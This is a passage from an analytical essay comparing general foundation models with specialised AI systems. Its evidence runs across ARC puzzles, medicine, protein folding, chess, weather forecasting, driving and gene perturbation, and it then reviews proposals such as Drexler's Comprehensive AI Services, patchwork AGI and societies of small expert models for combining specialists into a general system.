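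The network stores a draft answer and a set of working notes as numbers. It revises the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses the notes to revise the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organisation that runs the tests, the network solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general model of that year, solved 37% and 5%. But xAI's Grok 4 had already reached 67% and 16%, so the network never held the lead, though its results were remarkable for its tiny size.

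The gap soon became very large. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 77% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize organisation verified both results.

The small network still shows that a system can solve many of these puzzles with no language and very few parameters. It is less clear whether the network learned to reason in general. During training, it receives a label for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle's example pairs. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the network's accuracy falls to zero when the label is replaced with a blank or random one. It also finds that voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 percentage points to the score, and that the network reached most of its accuracy in the first cycle. The network has to train on a new puzzle before attempting it, whereas a person who understands the idea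 of such puzzles can attempt a new one at once.

### Size, exposure and training

Model size confounds nearly all these comparisons. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* finds that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but notes that this does not show medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the two groups also differed in generation and scale of training. When researchers hold size roughly constant, specialisation usually helps. *Medmarks* (2026) compares recent medical models with the general models they were built from and finds that the medical versions do better on most of its datasets. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models at reading medical images, and that its smallest version cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive competitor.

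Even within one field, whether a general or specialized model does better depends on the task. On *PsychiatryBench*, the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. MedGemma beat almost all the general models at assigning specific diagnoses but was behind the best of them at planning a patient's care.

General models therefore tend to outperform specialised ones because they are bigger, even though a specialised model tends to be better for its size. Money probably explains much of the difference in size. A company can spread the cost of a huge general model over customers in every field, but Bloomberg had to justify its model by its value to finance alone. This supports the first-arrival claim, that the first AGI will be built on a foundation model, more than the necessity claim, because a specialised system of equal size might be as good or better in its field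 if someone had the money and data to train it.

General models may also have seen the test questions in training. Nori and colleagues kept a fifth of each dataset aside while they designed their prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well on those questions. This rules out prompts fitted to particular questions, but GPT-4 could still have read the questions in pre-training, although they found that it performed similarly on exam questions behind a paywall. In the ARC tests, Gemini 3 referred to the correct colours in its reasoning even though the prompt contained only digits and did not say which colours they stood for. *ARC Prize 2025* takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. Prior exposure cannot explain all the results, though, because the 2025 Olympiad problems were new and GPT-5.2 kept its lead on the medical benchmark designed to prevent exposure.

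Training in the field itself is the hardest confound to remove. Google said it trained its Olympiad model on theorem-proving data and gave it high-quality solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than methods made for the contest, but it did not publish the training data. These models are general in that they can also write code and discuss history, but their mathematical skill may come mostly from training in mathematics.

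*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) defines a "specialized generalist" as a system that surpasses 90% of human experts in at least one field and is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of others. The paper counts GPT-4 with Medprompt as an early example. On this view, a developer reaches AGI by adding expert skills to a broad base until the system is expert in nearly all fields, so the base is essential but does not supply the expertise by itself.

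Separating the two explanations would require pre-training a large model on mathematics alone, giving it the same reinforcement learning as a general model and comparing the results. AlphaProof comes closest among the cases here, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean for its training. Breadth and practice may also reinforce each other, as Huan and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning suggest. However, developers' spending on training tasks for separate industries is a sign that the benefit is limited. Intensive specialised training on a broad base best explains the mathematical results, which give only modest support to the idea that breadth alone produces expertise.

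Most of the specialised systems in these comparisons relied on a foundation model. Med-PaLM 2 and MedGemma are fine-tuned general models, and half of BloombergGPT's training text was general. When such systems lose to a larger general model, the result is little evidence of what domain-specific systems could achieve on their own. The conditional random field and the Tiny Recursive Model are much better examples of systems without broad training. Both performed impressively for their size and depended on training examples from the exact task being tested.

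### Text and code

General models have overtaken specialised systems mainly where people can do the work in text or code. Examples include financial questions, medical exams, mathematical proofs and even ARC puzzles, whose grids are given to language models as rows of digits. Pre-training supplies a huge number of examples of such work, and a program can often check the answer, which makes reinforcement learning easier.

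General models have not overtaken specialised systems on every text task. Two exceptions are sorting headlines and linking medical terms, which require an exact choice from a fixed list and for which developers can collect many labelled examples. Maurer and colleagues' theorem may explain these exceptions, since a task with plenty of its own data gains little from what it shares with other tasks. Outside text, MedGemma's results on medical images favour specialisation, as do many results on proteins, games and weather. In the hospital dispute, a general model would therefore be more likely to replace the system that interprets the contract than the one that reads the scan.

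## Where do specialised systems still win, and why?

Specialised systems are still the best at predicting protein shapes, playing chess and forecasting the weather, and Waymo's driverless taxis run on software that can only drive. No general language model has replaced any of them. But specialisation does not guarantee success. In parts of biology, large models trained on data from a whole field have struggled to beat one-line formulas.

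### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Every two years, researchers test methods for predicting the shape from the amino acid sequence in CASP, a contest that uses proteins with unpublished structures. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won with 244.0 points, against 92.1 for the runner-up, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

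Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a network that takes in the protein's sequence together with the sequences of related proteins, and computes the position of every atom except hydrogen. It works in four steps:

1. A search program finds related sequences in large databases and lines them up, so that corresponding amino acids fall in the same column.
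2. A stack of 48 network blocks, called the Evoformer, looks for relationships between the columns. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other. Columns that change together are therefore a clue that two parts of the chain are close.
3. Eight more blocks turn these relationships into coordinates.
4. The network feeds its output back in and repeats the calculation to refine the shape.

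Finding and aligning the related sequences takes time. *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* compares AlphaFold 2 with two faster systems, ESMFold and OmegaFold, which use a protein language model instead of aligning sequences. A protein language model learns from huge numbers of protein sequences, much as an ordinary language model learns from text. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that ESMFold has predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins.

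General language models do far worse at this task. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without using tools. They scored the answers on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224, while a chain that wanders through space at random scored about 0.14. Those proteins came from three sets, 60 from each, and the same paper tested specialised systems on the full sets:

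| System | Development set | CASP16 | Structures from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE, with related sequences | 0.938 | 0.872 | 0.958 |
| ESMFold | 0.869 | 0.762 | 0.905 |
| SimpleFold-3B | 0.842 | 0.704 | 0.938 |
| Calpha | 0.808 | 0.635 | 0.900 |
| OpenDDE, without related sequences | 0.438 | 0.368 | 0.370 |

(CASP16 is the most informative column. On the 2025 structures, simply copying the most similar structure in the training data scores 0.844, compared with 0.469 on CASP16.)

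OpenDDE loses more than half its score without related sequences, so much of its accuracy comes from evidence that nobody gave the chat models. ESMFold does well without them because it learned the evolutionary patterns in training.

Despite their failure, the chat models have clearly learned something about protein structure that they cannot express as coordinates. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, gave models the sequences of 20 active enzymes and of copies with one essential amino acid changed. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon classified all the originals as active and none of the altered copies. On 12 proteins without close relatives among older known structures, 19% to 37% of these models' predictions about which distant parts of the chain touch were correct, compared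 with 2% by chance. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 8%. Mungall and Joachimiak did not run AlphaFold on these proteins, so the size of the remaining gap between it and the general models is unknown.

Calpha is an attempt to build the missing skill into a general model. A 9-billion-parameter language model reads a sequence, along with features from a protein language model, and passes its internal state to SimpleFold, which generates the coordinates. The general model sits between two specialists. Liu and colleagues found no case in which this was more accurate than connecting the specialists directly, and it was less accurate on chains of 300 to 600 amino acids. The two versions also differed in their training, so the language model may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. Training on proteins also lowered the language model's score on 350 general exam questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.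 Goldfeder and colleagues predict this kind of negative transfer, though a much larger model might lose less.

### Board games

Like AlphaGo, the best chess programs judge positions and search through possible continuations. In AlphaZero, a neural network looks at a position s and returns two things: a probability P(s, a) for each legal move a, which reflects how promising the move looks, and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores the game move by move. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

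Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result so far after that move, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and c sets how much weight the search gives to exploration. Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.5 and 60 visits scores 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. Another with Q = 0.05, P = 0.2 and 9 visits scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The search tries the second move next, because its lower visit count gives it the higher score.

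After many such passes, AlphaZero plays a move the search visited often. In training, the network learns to predict the moves the search visited most and the final result of the game. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. In a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

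Stockfish relies more on speed. It examined about 60 million positions a second in that match, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000. It abandons a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than an alternative it has already found. Since 2020 it has evaluated positions with a small neural network. A move changes only a few squares, so the program updates the affected part of the calculation and reuses the rest. Current versions are much stronger than the one AlphaZero beat.

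General language models play chess without this machinery. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for such models on the data-science site Kaggle, and Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1200, the level of a casual club player. Carlsen's own rating peaked at 2882, and the top engines are rated above 3500. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so its rating is a poor guide to how well they play now, but the gap they had to close was very large.

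The Transformer, the network design behind language models, can play strong chess when trained specifically for it, so the design is not what limits language models at the game. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters only on chess, using positions from 10 million games. They used judgements of each possible move by Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, as the correct answers. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, without any search during play.

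### Weather

Traditional weather forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell on a supercomputer. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network published in 2023, instead learned to forecast from about four decades of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses each prediction to make the next. Forty steps give a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the combinations of quantity, height and lead time that DeepMind tested.

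*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho et al., 2026) cites GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 as evidence that narrow models can achieve what broad ones cannot with a similar amount of computing power. That is reasonable, but GraphCast relied partly on physical simulation, the older method it replaces. Its training data came from a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with such a simulation.

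Aurora, which Cristian Bodnar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a different kind of specialised system. They pre-trained a network with 1.3 billion parameters on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it separately to predict air pollution, ocean waves, the paths of tropical cyclones and high-resolution weather. It did better than forecasts in regular use in all four areas, with a small fraction of the computation. Like a protein model, Aurora counts as domain-specific here even though it fits the original definition of a foundation model.

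Its success is good evidence for transfer among tasks that share the same physics. Air pollution has a much shorter data record than the weather, and the same winds carry heat and smoke, so Maurer and colleagues' theory would predict the most benefit here. That success gives no reason to expect that adding novels or legal contracts to the training data would improve the forecasts further.

### Driving and robots

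Transformer reports that Waymo's software has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. It cannot do anything else. The journalist who wrote the article needed 50 supervised hours to get a Florida driving licence. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's software has driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads. The software drives well, but by Chollet's standard it is a very poor learner.

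Waymo's software is used only for driving, but it was developed with help from a general model. Waymo explained in December 2025 that part of its system is a vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, for unusual scenes that call for general knowledge. A faster part handles the data from the car's sensors. Waymo distils these large models into smaller ones that can run in the car. A Waymo taxi is therefore weaker evidence of what specialised systems can do on their own than Stockfish or GraphCast, which contain nothing from a general model.

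Robotics has moved further in the same direction. A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In 2023 Google DeepMind built one, RT-2, by fine-tuning a vision-language model to output motor commands as text. The robot could then follow some instructions about objects that were missing from its robot training data, because the model's web training data had covered them. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence released π0, which adds a separate component to a vision-language model to generate up to 50 movement commands a second. It was trained on data from several types of robot and could fold laundry.

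Nobody has tested Waymo's system and generalist robot policies on a common task. Waymo has a long record of driving among the public without a human driver, whereas researchers usually test a generalist policy on many tasks, with a modest number of attempts at each. The generalist policies are more versatile, but the evidence that Waymo's system is reliable is much stronger. Goldfeder and colleagues use folding laundry as an example of a job for a specialist, but π0 learned to do it by building on a model trained on images and text from many fields.

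### Foundation models against simple baselines

Biologists can turn a gene up or down in living cells and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. Testing every gene and every combination would be far too expensive, so they want a model that can predict the results. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models of the cell and two other deep-learning systems in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. One experiment used data on 100 genes turned up individually and 124 pairs turned up together. They fine-tuned the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of the other half. They repeated the test with five random splits.

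Their main baseline simply adds the separate effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_0 is the activity of a gene in untreated cells, on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B are its activity after biologists turn up gene A or gene B alone. If the activity is normally 5, rises to 7 with A and to 6 with B, the formula predicts 8 when both are turned up. All seven systems had larger errors than the formula. The formula cannot predict cases where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested those separately. None of the systems found these cases better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

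Another test was to predict the effects of altering genes that had never been altered in the training data. No deep-learning system consistently did better than simply predicting the average of the training results. A simple linear model beat every other method when it had first been trained on similar experiments in a different type of cell. Pre-training on millions of cells with unaltered genes helped little, so the kind of data seems to have mattered more than the amount.

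Other researchers disputed the scoring. Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, tested 13 measures on 14 datasets and found that several common measures often fail to separate good predictions from useless ones. On the measures that passed their checks, deep-learning models beat the average and the linear baselines, and in some cases even the additive formula. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, partly reconciles these findings. It reports that baselines nearly solve about 40% of cases but do poorly on about 30%. Deep models do better on those harder cases, where they identify which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. Average scores hide this because easy cases dominate most tests.

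The newest comparisons still don't show a clear win for foundation models. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, September 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets. No method consistently generalised to new cell types, and fine-tuned foundation models tended to predict effects too close to the average. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, October 2026), the best of eight methods overall was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, using a catalogue of gene functions that biologists maintain. The runner-up was another random forest that used features from a foundation model, so pre-training had some value, though less than the catalogue. The original claim that deep learning adds nothing over simple baselines now looks too strong, but nobody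 has yet built the general model of the cell that researchers hoped for.

In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on more than 50 tasks in three other fields. They compared each field's foundation models with models trained only on each task's data. In genomics and satellite imaging, a program adapted the design of a standard image network to each task. Over 18 genomics tasks, these networks averaged 0.761, against 0.725 for the best foundation model, even though they had at most 10.5 million parameters and some of the foundation models had 2.5 billion. On satellite images they scored 77.9, slightly below the best foundation model's 78.8.

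For time series, such as electricity use over several weeks, Xu and colleagues used a method about a century old. It predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

x_t = b + w₁ · x_(t−1) + w₂ · x_(t−2) + … + w_k · x_(t−k)

With k = 512, the formula has 513 parameters to fit. Its average error was 0.551, compared with 0.538 for the best foundation model, which had 5 million parameters. Earlier researchers had dismissed the method after trying it with k no larger than 5.

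When Xu and colleagues cut the training data for each task to a fifth, only one foundation model beat their approach on satellite images, one on time series and two in genomics. This test addresses a possible objection that most of the tasks had plenty of training data, while pre-training should matter most when data is scarce. The results are from 2024, and newer models may rank differently. The comparisons are also all between domain-specific systems, so they show only that pre-training does not guarantee better performance, even within one field.

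### Why specialists lead where they do

Most of these fields use data other than text, which explains part of the pattern. A language model learns little about the atmosphere from written descriptions of storms, whereas GraphCast learned from weather measurements. But chess moves are easy to write as text, and the web contains millions of recorded games. Protein sequences are strings of letters too, which may be why chat models can spot a damaged enzyme. Developers can add new kinds of data to a general model, as the makers of robot policies have done, so the specialists' advantage may not last.

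Another possible reason is that some fields have an exact simulator or an exact score. Chess has both, since its rules let AlphaZero generate 44 million training games, each with an indisputable result. Leitão Filho and colleagues applied the same idea to engineering by training a 37.5-million-parameter model on solutions that a physics program had computed for loaded beams. Proteins and weather have no perfect simulator, but experiments or the next day's measurements can show whether a prediction was right. Gene perturbation is consistent with this explanation, because researchers there cannot agree on a score and there is no clear winner. However, exact scores have also helped general models overtake specialists in mathematics, so a good score makes a field easier to master but doesn't determine which kind of system will master it first.

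Time limits matter most for driving. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in a second, which leaves no time for a model to write out a page of reasoning. A biologist, who can wait minutes for a structure, is under no such pressure, nor is a forecaster looking ten days ahead. Time also matters in chess, even though a player may have minutes for a move, because a search needs thousands of judgements in that time and each must take little computation. A model the size of GPT-3 performs about 350 billion operations for every token it reads, so matching AlphaZero's 60,000 positions a second would take about 20 quadrillion operations a second even if each position took up a single token. Small specialised networks therefore have an advantage wherever a system must evaluate many possibilities.

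Symmetry is the weakest explanation, because building it in can save data but specialists can lead without it. A protein has the same shape whichever way it is turned, and AlphaFold 2's designers built this fact into the network so that the network did not have to learn it from examples. This was once a strong argument for tailor-made designs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) dropped much of this machinery from the successor they introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The newer model starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure, as *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains. SimpleFold goes further and uses a standard Transformer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it beat ESMFold on one set and lost on two,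 although it had trained partly on structures predicted by earlier systems. AlphaZero also made no use of the symmetries of the Go board.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's Bitter Lesson and expect developers to need less and less knowledge about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but they think such a system will still benefit from training only on proteins. The history from AlphaFold 2 to SimpleFold supports the first prediction. The benefit of training only on proteins is less certain, because nobody has trained a very large general model on protein structures as intensively as developers have trained the specialised ones.

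In the clearest wins, developers had a vast amount of data or practice on the exact task and an undisputed way to measure success, and the general models had not been through the same training. This explanation is simpler than any of the four candidates, and it also accounts for the disappointing results of specialised foundation models on gene perturbation, where experiments that alter genes are scarce compared with observations of undisturbed cells. If it is right, specialists lead partly because of where laboratories have chosen to spend their effort, and general models could close some of the gap with the same training. General models would still be slower and more expensive to run, but that matters less when they can call a specialist as a tool.

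Stockfish and GraphCast show that a system can be the best in its field without a foundation model. They do not show that enough such systems would add up to general intelligence, because the conditions that allowed them to succeed are rare. Most kinds of work have neither 40 years of archived measurements nor rules from which a program can generate millions of practice games. A collection of AlphaFold, Stockfish, GraphCast and Waymo's driver would be superhuman at several things but unable to operate the weaving mill's new loom. Adding a fifth system would require another large dataset and another team of engineers, and it would cover one more field without making the collection any better at learning a sixth.

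## How would separate specialists be combined into a general system?

A group of specialists needs a way to divide work among its members and a way to acquire skills that none of them has. Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that human intelligence arises from many simple agents working together, and three more recent proposals apply a similar idea to AI. They differ mainly in how the specialists are organised. One uses an automated research process, another uses a network of agents that nobody designed as a whole, and the third uses an orchestrator that directs many small expert models.

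### Services that build new services

A fixed collection of specialists cannot operate the weaving mill's new loom. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that the collection itself develop new specialists, and he calls such a system Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In a post summarising the proposal, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task with limits on its output, resources and time. These limits do not restrict the knowledge a service can use. A translation service could draw on history, chemistry and psychology, but its work ends when the translation is complete.

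Drexler separates using a skill from developing it. A translation system does not need to be able to train translation systems, because a separate development service can collect data from every copy in use, train a better version, test it and send it out. Driverless cars that pool their data can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. Developing a service includes interpreting the customer's request, asking for clarification, suggesting a design, building and testing the system, and monitoring it afterwards. Each of these steps is also a task that a service could do.

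Drexler argues that AI will eventually automate AI research because it consists of human tasks, all of which he assumes advances in AI will automate. The argument is valid, but its premise already grants that AI can do everything people do. It shows that general ability could take the form of services if AI reaches it at all, but does not establish whether narrow systems can get that far. Drexler expected fundamental innovations, such as new network designs, to depend on human insight for some time.

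A large collection also needs a quick way to find the right service for a task. Drexler suggests embeddings, in which a neural network turns each task and each service into a list of numbers, or vector. Training would place each task close to the services that do it well. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| · |s|)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each vector has only three numbers, for how much a job involves images, language and medicine. A request to read a chest scan might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.99 to a scan-reading service at (1, 0, 1) and 0.08 to a contract-reading service at (0, 1, 0). Real embeddings would be much longer and would also represent needs such as the speed and type of output the customer wants. Drexler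 cites a search algorithm that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than 10 million vectors within milliseconds.

When no existing service is close enough, Drexler would pass the request to a meta-learning system, which has learned to train new systems for a family of related tasks. If that fails, a broader research service that uses more resources would look for new network designs, training methods and data. The first mill with the new loom would wait while the collection gathered data and trained a loom service, but later mills could use that service at once. Drexler concludes that an integrated set of services that can extend itself in this way is general artificial intelligence.

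Under Chollet's definition, the intelligence of such a system would depend on how much practice it needed for each new skill. Some tasks may not have enough data to practice on. Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on Shah's post, asking how anyone could build a service to judge how disruptive a new technology will be, since there are few past cases and the next one may not resemble them. Shah had no detailed answer, and saw CAIS mainly as a projection from past progress, in which AI systems have taken on increasingly complex tasks.

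### Patchwork AGI

General ability could also emerge without anyone planning it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not general on their own. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. An agent that lacked a skill would delegate the work to one that had it, or break the task into smaller pieces and try again. On this view, AGI would be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, and no single agent would possess it.

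Agents can differ even if they use the same underlying model. One may have access to web search and another may be able to run code. Developers also surround a model with scaffolding, software that controls the steps it takes, and often tailor this software to one field, which makes the agent perform somewhat worse in others. To combine their skills, agents must be able to find and communicate with each other, so Tomašev and colleagues stress the importance of common protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol provides a standard way to connect models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents describe what they can do and send each other tasks.

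The network might not need a central orchestrator, because agents could look each other up in a directory or buy skills in a market. But a new, better orchestrator could suddenly make a network of existing agents much more capable. Without one, the network might improve gradually, at a speed that depends on how cheaply companies could replace human work with agents. Tomašev and colleagues also allow the network to include people. They would still count it as AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals, coordinated the work and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs.

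A patchwork might have no obvious moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise it by whether the network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They suggest monitoring

- the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete
- how quickly new collaborations produce new capabilities
- whether stable groups form within the network and exchange large amounts of information.

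These criteria apply to the whole network, so a collection of specialists could meet them. But they do not specify how many kinds of thinking are enough. It is also hard to show that no member could solve a task alone, because an agent that fails by itself might succeed with the same tools and computing time as the whole group.

A network can also add less as individual agents improve. Tomašev and colleagues observed that most models could not yet complete software tasks that take people three hours. METR, which measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The hypothesis could still be right, but individual agents were improving quickly while the network was supposed to be forming.

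### Societies of small expert models

Belova and colleagues propose a more deliberate design. They want to build "domain-specific superintelligence", small language models that surpass people in one field each, and to connect them in an organised society. Their models would have perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters. To train one, developers first turn the knowledge of a field into a knowledge graph, a set of facts in the form (thing, relation, thing). Two such facts are

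- (clarithromycin, inhibits, CYP3A4)
- (CYP3A4, breaks down, simvastatin)

One fact links an antibiotic to a liver enzyme, and another links the same enzyme to a drug that lowers cholesterol. Together, they imply that the antibiotic can make the other drug build up in the body. A program can generate a question from each such path of links and use the path to write out the reasoning behind the answer. Paths with more links, or "hops", give harder questions.

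Belova and colleagues report that researchers used a medical graph to generate more than 24,000 reasoning tasks and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on them. The model outperformed larger general models on ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions from 15 areas of medicine. In a related project, researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a 14-billion-parameter model for following the links in the graph. They trained it on paths of one to three hops, but it could also answer questions requiring four or five, and it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions.

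This is good evidence that a small model can learn to combine facts in ways it did not practise. However, the tests closely matched the training, since both used chains of medical facts. On LiveMedBench's medical cases, GPT-5.2 scored well above every medical model. The graph method also requires knowledge that people can write as separate facts. It could turn the loom's manual into a graph, but not the feel for the machine that a weaver gets from practice.

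In the society of experts that Belova and colleagues describe, a small general model clarifies the request, divides it and decides which experts to call and in what order. In a case of diabetic kidney disease, for example, the drug expert needs an assessment of the patient's kidneys before it can judge whether a drug is safe. Experts can also question each other. Before answering, the system compares the experts' findings and checks them against something outside the models, such as clinical guidelines, a simulation or a formal proof checker.

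Belova and colleagues warn that expert models that communicate only in ordinary language may misinterpret each other's messages, make inconsistent assumptions or duplicate work. They propose that the models exchange facts from their graphs, equations or formal proofs where possible. Standard connections of this kind would also let a hospital add a model for a rare disease without retraining the others, though the orchestrator would have to learn when to use it. The society would become more general as its developers added experts, so it would expand into new fields much more slowly than Drexler's services unless adding experts was also automated.

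### One request, step by step

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the division of work with a financial report that no single agent in the group can produce. Agent A is the orchestrator, B searches for information, C extracts figures from documents and D runs code. Suppose a customer asks whether a retailer's business is becoming more profitable. With a checking step like the one Belova and colleagues recommend, the work might go as follows:

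1. **Decompose.** A divides the question into finding the company's accounts and market news, extracting the figures, and analysing the trend. It notes that C cannot start until B has found the accounts.
2. **Route.** A matches each piece to an agent, using descriptions of what the agents can do.
3. **Execute.** B finds the accounts for two years. C reports that revenue rose from $200 million to $230 million, and net income from $10 million to $13 million. D calculates that the profit margin rose from 5.0% to 5.7%.
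4. **Check.** Another program compares C's figures with the accounts and repeats D's calculation. Both are correct.
5. **Join.** A combines the results with the market news and reports that the business has become more profitable.

Now suppose a footnote in the second year's accounts says that $4 million of the income came from selling a warehouse. Excluding the sale, net income fell to $9 million and the margin to 3.9%. The answer is misleading even though every agent followed its instructions. C's instructions covered only revenue and net income, and D never received the accounts. The check missed the problem because it tested each agent's work against that agent's own instructions.

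A better orchestrator would have requested unusual items from C. But recognizing that such items matter requires an understanding of accounts, so the orchestrator also needs some of the expertise that was supposed to belong to the specialists.

### How errors build up

If a job has n hand-offs between specialists, each succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. At 95% reliability per hand-off, a job with ten hand-offs succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and a job with twenty succeeds about 36% of the time.

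A check can improve these odds a great deal. Suppose it detects a fraction c of the failures and the responsible agent then gets one more attempt. Each step now succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) · c · p

If a check after each step catches 80% of failures and each caught failure is retried once, a step's chance of success is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and all ten steps succeed about 89% of the time. Checking only the finished report and repeating the whole job once gives a 79% chance of success, even if that check also catches 80% of failures. Each repeat also takes ten times as much work as repeating one step.

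These figures assume that the check is independent of the work. A checker that is a copy of the agent it checks may miss the same errors. If it detects only 20% of errors, ten steps succeed only 66% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that digital agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. Belova and colleagues value diversity because different models are less likely to fail in the same way. Both effects are plausible, so a team of copies may cooperate more smoothly but be worse at noticing its own mistakes.

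A single agent that works through ten steps also accumulates errors, so this arithmetic is not a reason to prefer one agent over several. But a single agent can still look at the accounts at the last step, whereas the last agent in a team may have only what the others passed on.

### Can every task be divided?

AI safety researchers raised this problem as soon as Drexler's report appeared. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, gave the example of writing that essay, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on wide background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He did not see how several services could divide up the work of understanding an idea, or how a single service that understood it could pass that understanding to another service that wrote the essay.

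Ngo accepted that AGI might have separate parts, but he objected to designs in which people specify, or must at least be able to understand, what each part does and how it communicates with the others. He expected systems that learn their own internal structure to outperform such designs, because people don't know the best structure. He also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different tasks. If many services needed the same faculties, it would be more efficient to unify them in one system, especially if that system could learn new tasks as fast as people do.

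Shah agreed that a single system would eventually do better. In computer vision and language processing, networks that learned a whole task had overtaken systems that engineers had divided into stages. He expected structured collections to come first for any particular task because they need less computing power. Integrated systems would gradually replace them as computing power, data and model size increased.

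In emails replying to Shah, who published parts of them, Drexler said it was wrong to assume that a unified agent would be more integrated, flexible or efficient than comparable services. He attributed this assumption to an "illusion of simplicity", which arises when people put a complicated mechanism in an opaque box and stop thinking about its parts. He also wrote in his report that systems trained on seemingly indivisible tasks learn to divide the labour internally.

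This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a unified system is simple, but it only partly answers Ngo, who had already allowed for internal parts. In a single network, training can adjust every part to suit the others, including what they communicate. Separate services have to use channels that somebody defined in advance, such as a request for two figures from a set of accounts. Those channels also have advantages, as Shah acknowledged. People can inspect what passes through them and test each service separately, even if they cannot see how the service works inside.

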